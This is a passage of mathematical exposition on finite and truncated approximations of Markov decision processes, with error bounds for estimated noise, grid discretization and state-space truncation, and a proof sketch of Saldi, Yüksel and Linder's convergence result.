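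If the decision maker knows the autoregressive equation but estimates the noise distribution from $n$ past draws, the error in the value is 32.14 times the error in the sample mean. This error is typically about 0.32 for $n = 10{,}000$ and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The $W_1$ distance shrinks more slowly when the noise has three or more dimensions, because it measures the largest error over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Zhou and colleagues therefore work with the expectation of just one function, the true value function, which does not depend on the sample.

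When the whole transition law is unknown, they divide a bounded state space into $M$ cells and estimate the probabilities of moving between cells. If $h$ is the largest cell diameter and the sample contains $N_0$ independent transitions for each cell and action, the expected loss from the resulting policy is at most a constant times

$$h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M|A|)}{N_0}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. They remark that the sample size they need falls as the dimension rises. This is true for a fixed number of cells, since a coarse grid does not deserve precise estimates. For a fixed accuracy the opposite holds. Halving the error in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many cells and, apart from logarithms, $2^{d+2}$ times as many transitions. That is a factor of 8 in one dimension and 32 in three. If the data come from one long trajectory, the factors are 16 and 256, provided that the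 trajectory visits all cells about equally often.

The part of the loss that comes from the cells alone is at most

$$\frac{2L_r h}{(1-\delta)^2(1-\delta L)}.$$

In the autoregressive example, restricted to $[-15,15]$ and divided into 3,000 cells of width 0.01, this is 7.1. The error in the value is at most 0.36, about a twentieth of that.

### Truncating the state space

Confining the state to an interval changes the model. Suppose that any next state outside $[-B,B]$ is moved to the nearest endpoint. The resulting $W_1$ error reaches its maximum at the right edge after an upward push. The next state there has mean $0.8B+1$, and the error is the expected amount by which it exceeds $B$.

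| $B$ | Largest $W_1$ error | Bound on the error in the value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 2.68 |
| 15 | 0.0085 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.00038 | 0.012 |

This works because the persistence of 0.8 pulls the state back from the edge. With $\rho = 1$ and no noise, an upward push from $B$ overshoots by 1 whatever $B$ is, so the bound stays at 90. The error at the edge equals this bound, but at state 0 it is $90\cdot0.9^B$, which is 0.46 for $B = 50$. The truncation error can therefore vanish at each state as $B$ grows without vanishing uniformly.

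Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2017), in *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes*, prove convergence of this kind in general. They cover the state space with growing compact sets $K_1 \subset K_2 \subset \dots$ and merge everything outside $K_n$ into one extra state, whose payoffs and transitions are averages over the outside states under some chosen distribution. One safe choice puts all the probability on a single outside state with nearly the smallest weight. On the real line, the extra state combines very high states with very low ones, and the values still converge.

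The assumptions are those of the existence theorem with a weight function, in the version that requires the expected weight $\int w\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$ to be continuous. Payoffs must also be continuous and the state space locally compact, as $\mathbb R^d$ is.

Continuity of the expected weight does the main work. It implies that for every compact set $K$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a larger compact set $K_\varepsilon$ with

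$$\int_{K_\varepsilon^c} w\,dQ(\cdot|s,a) < \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } s \in K \text{ and all actions } a.$$

For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $n$ such that the expected weight outside $K_n$ is below $\varepsilon$ for all states in $K$ and all actions. If not, then for some $\varepsilon > 0$ and every $n$, there would be a state in $K$ and an action with expected weight of at least $\varepsilon$ outside $K_n$. By compactness, a subsequence of these state-action pairs converges. Since the expected weight does not drop at the limit, the limit pair would have expected weight of at least $\varepsilon$ outside every $K_m$, which is impossible when its total expected weight is finite. The conclusion fails in the vanishing-prizes example because the actions $1/n$ keep an expected weight close to 1 outside any compact set.

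Convergence follows by induction on value iteration. Let $e_t(K)$ be the largest gap on $K$ between the $t$-th iterates of the true and the truncated problem. A multiple of $w$ bounds all the iterates, so for some constant $R$ and all large $n$,

$$e_{t+1}(K) \le \delta\,e_t(K_\varepsilon)+\delta R\varepsilon.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, if $e_t$ tends to 0 on every compact set as $n$ grows, so does $e_{t+1}$. Both value iterations converge geometrically in weighted norms, at rates that do not depend on $n$, so the value functions converge uniformly on each compact set. In the equilibrium proof of Anderson and colleagues, one can use a similar induction to compare the full and truncated models for a fixed belief.

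Each truncated problem has a compact state space, so a finite problem on a fine enough grid can approximate it. Saldi and colleagues prove that the policies from these finite problems, extended to the whole space, earn values that converge to $v$ at every state, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Under stronger continuity conditions, they obtain rates in the number of grid points for compact state spaces, and show that for a large class of problems no grid method can improve on the order of those rates.
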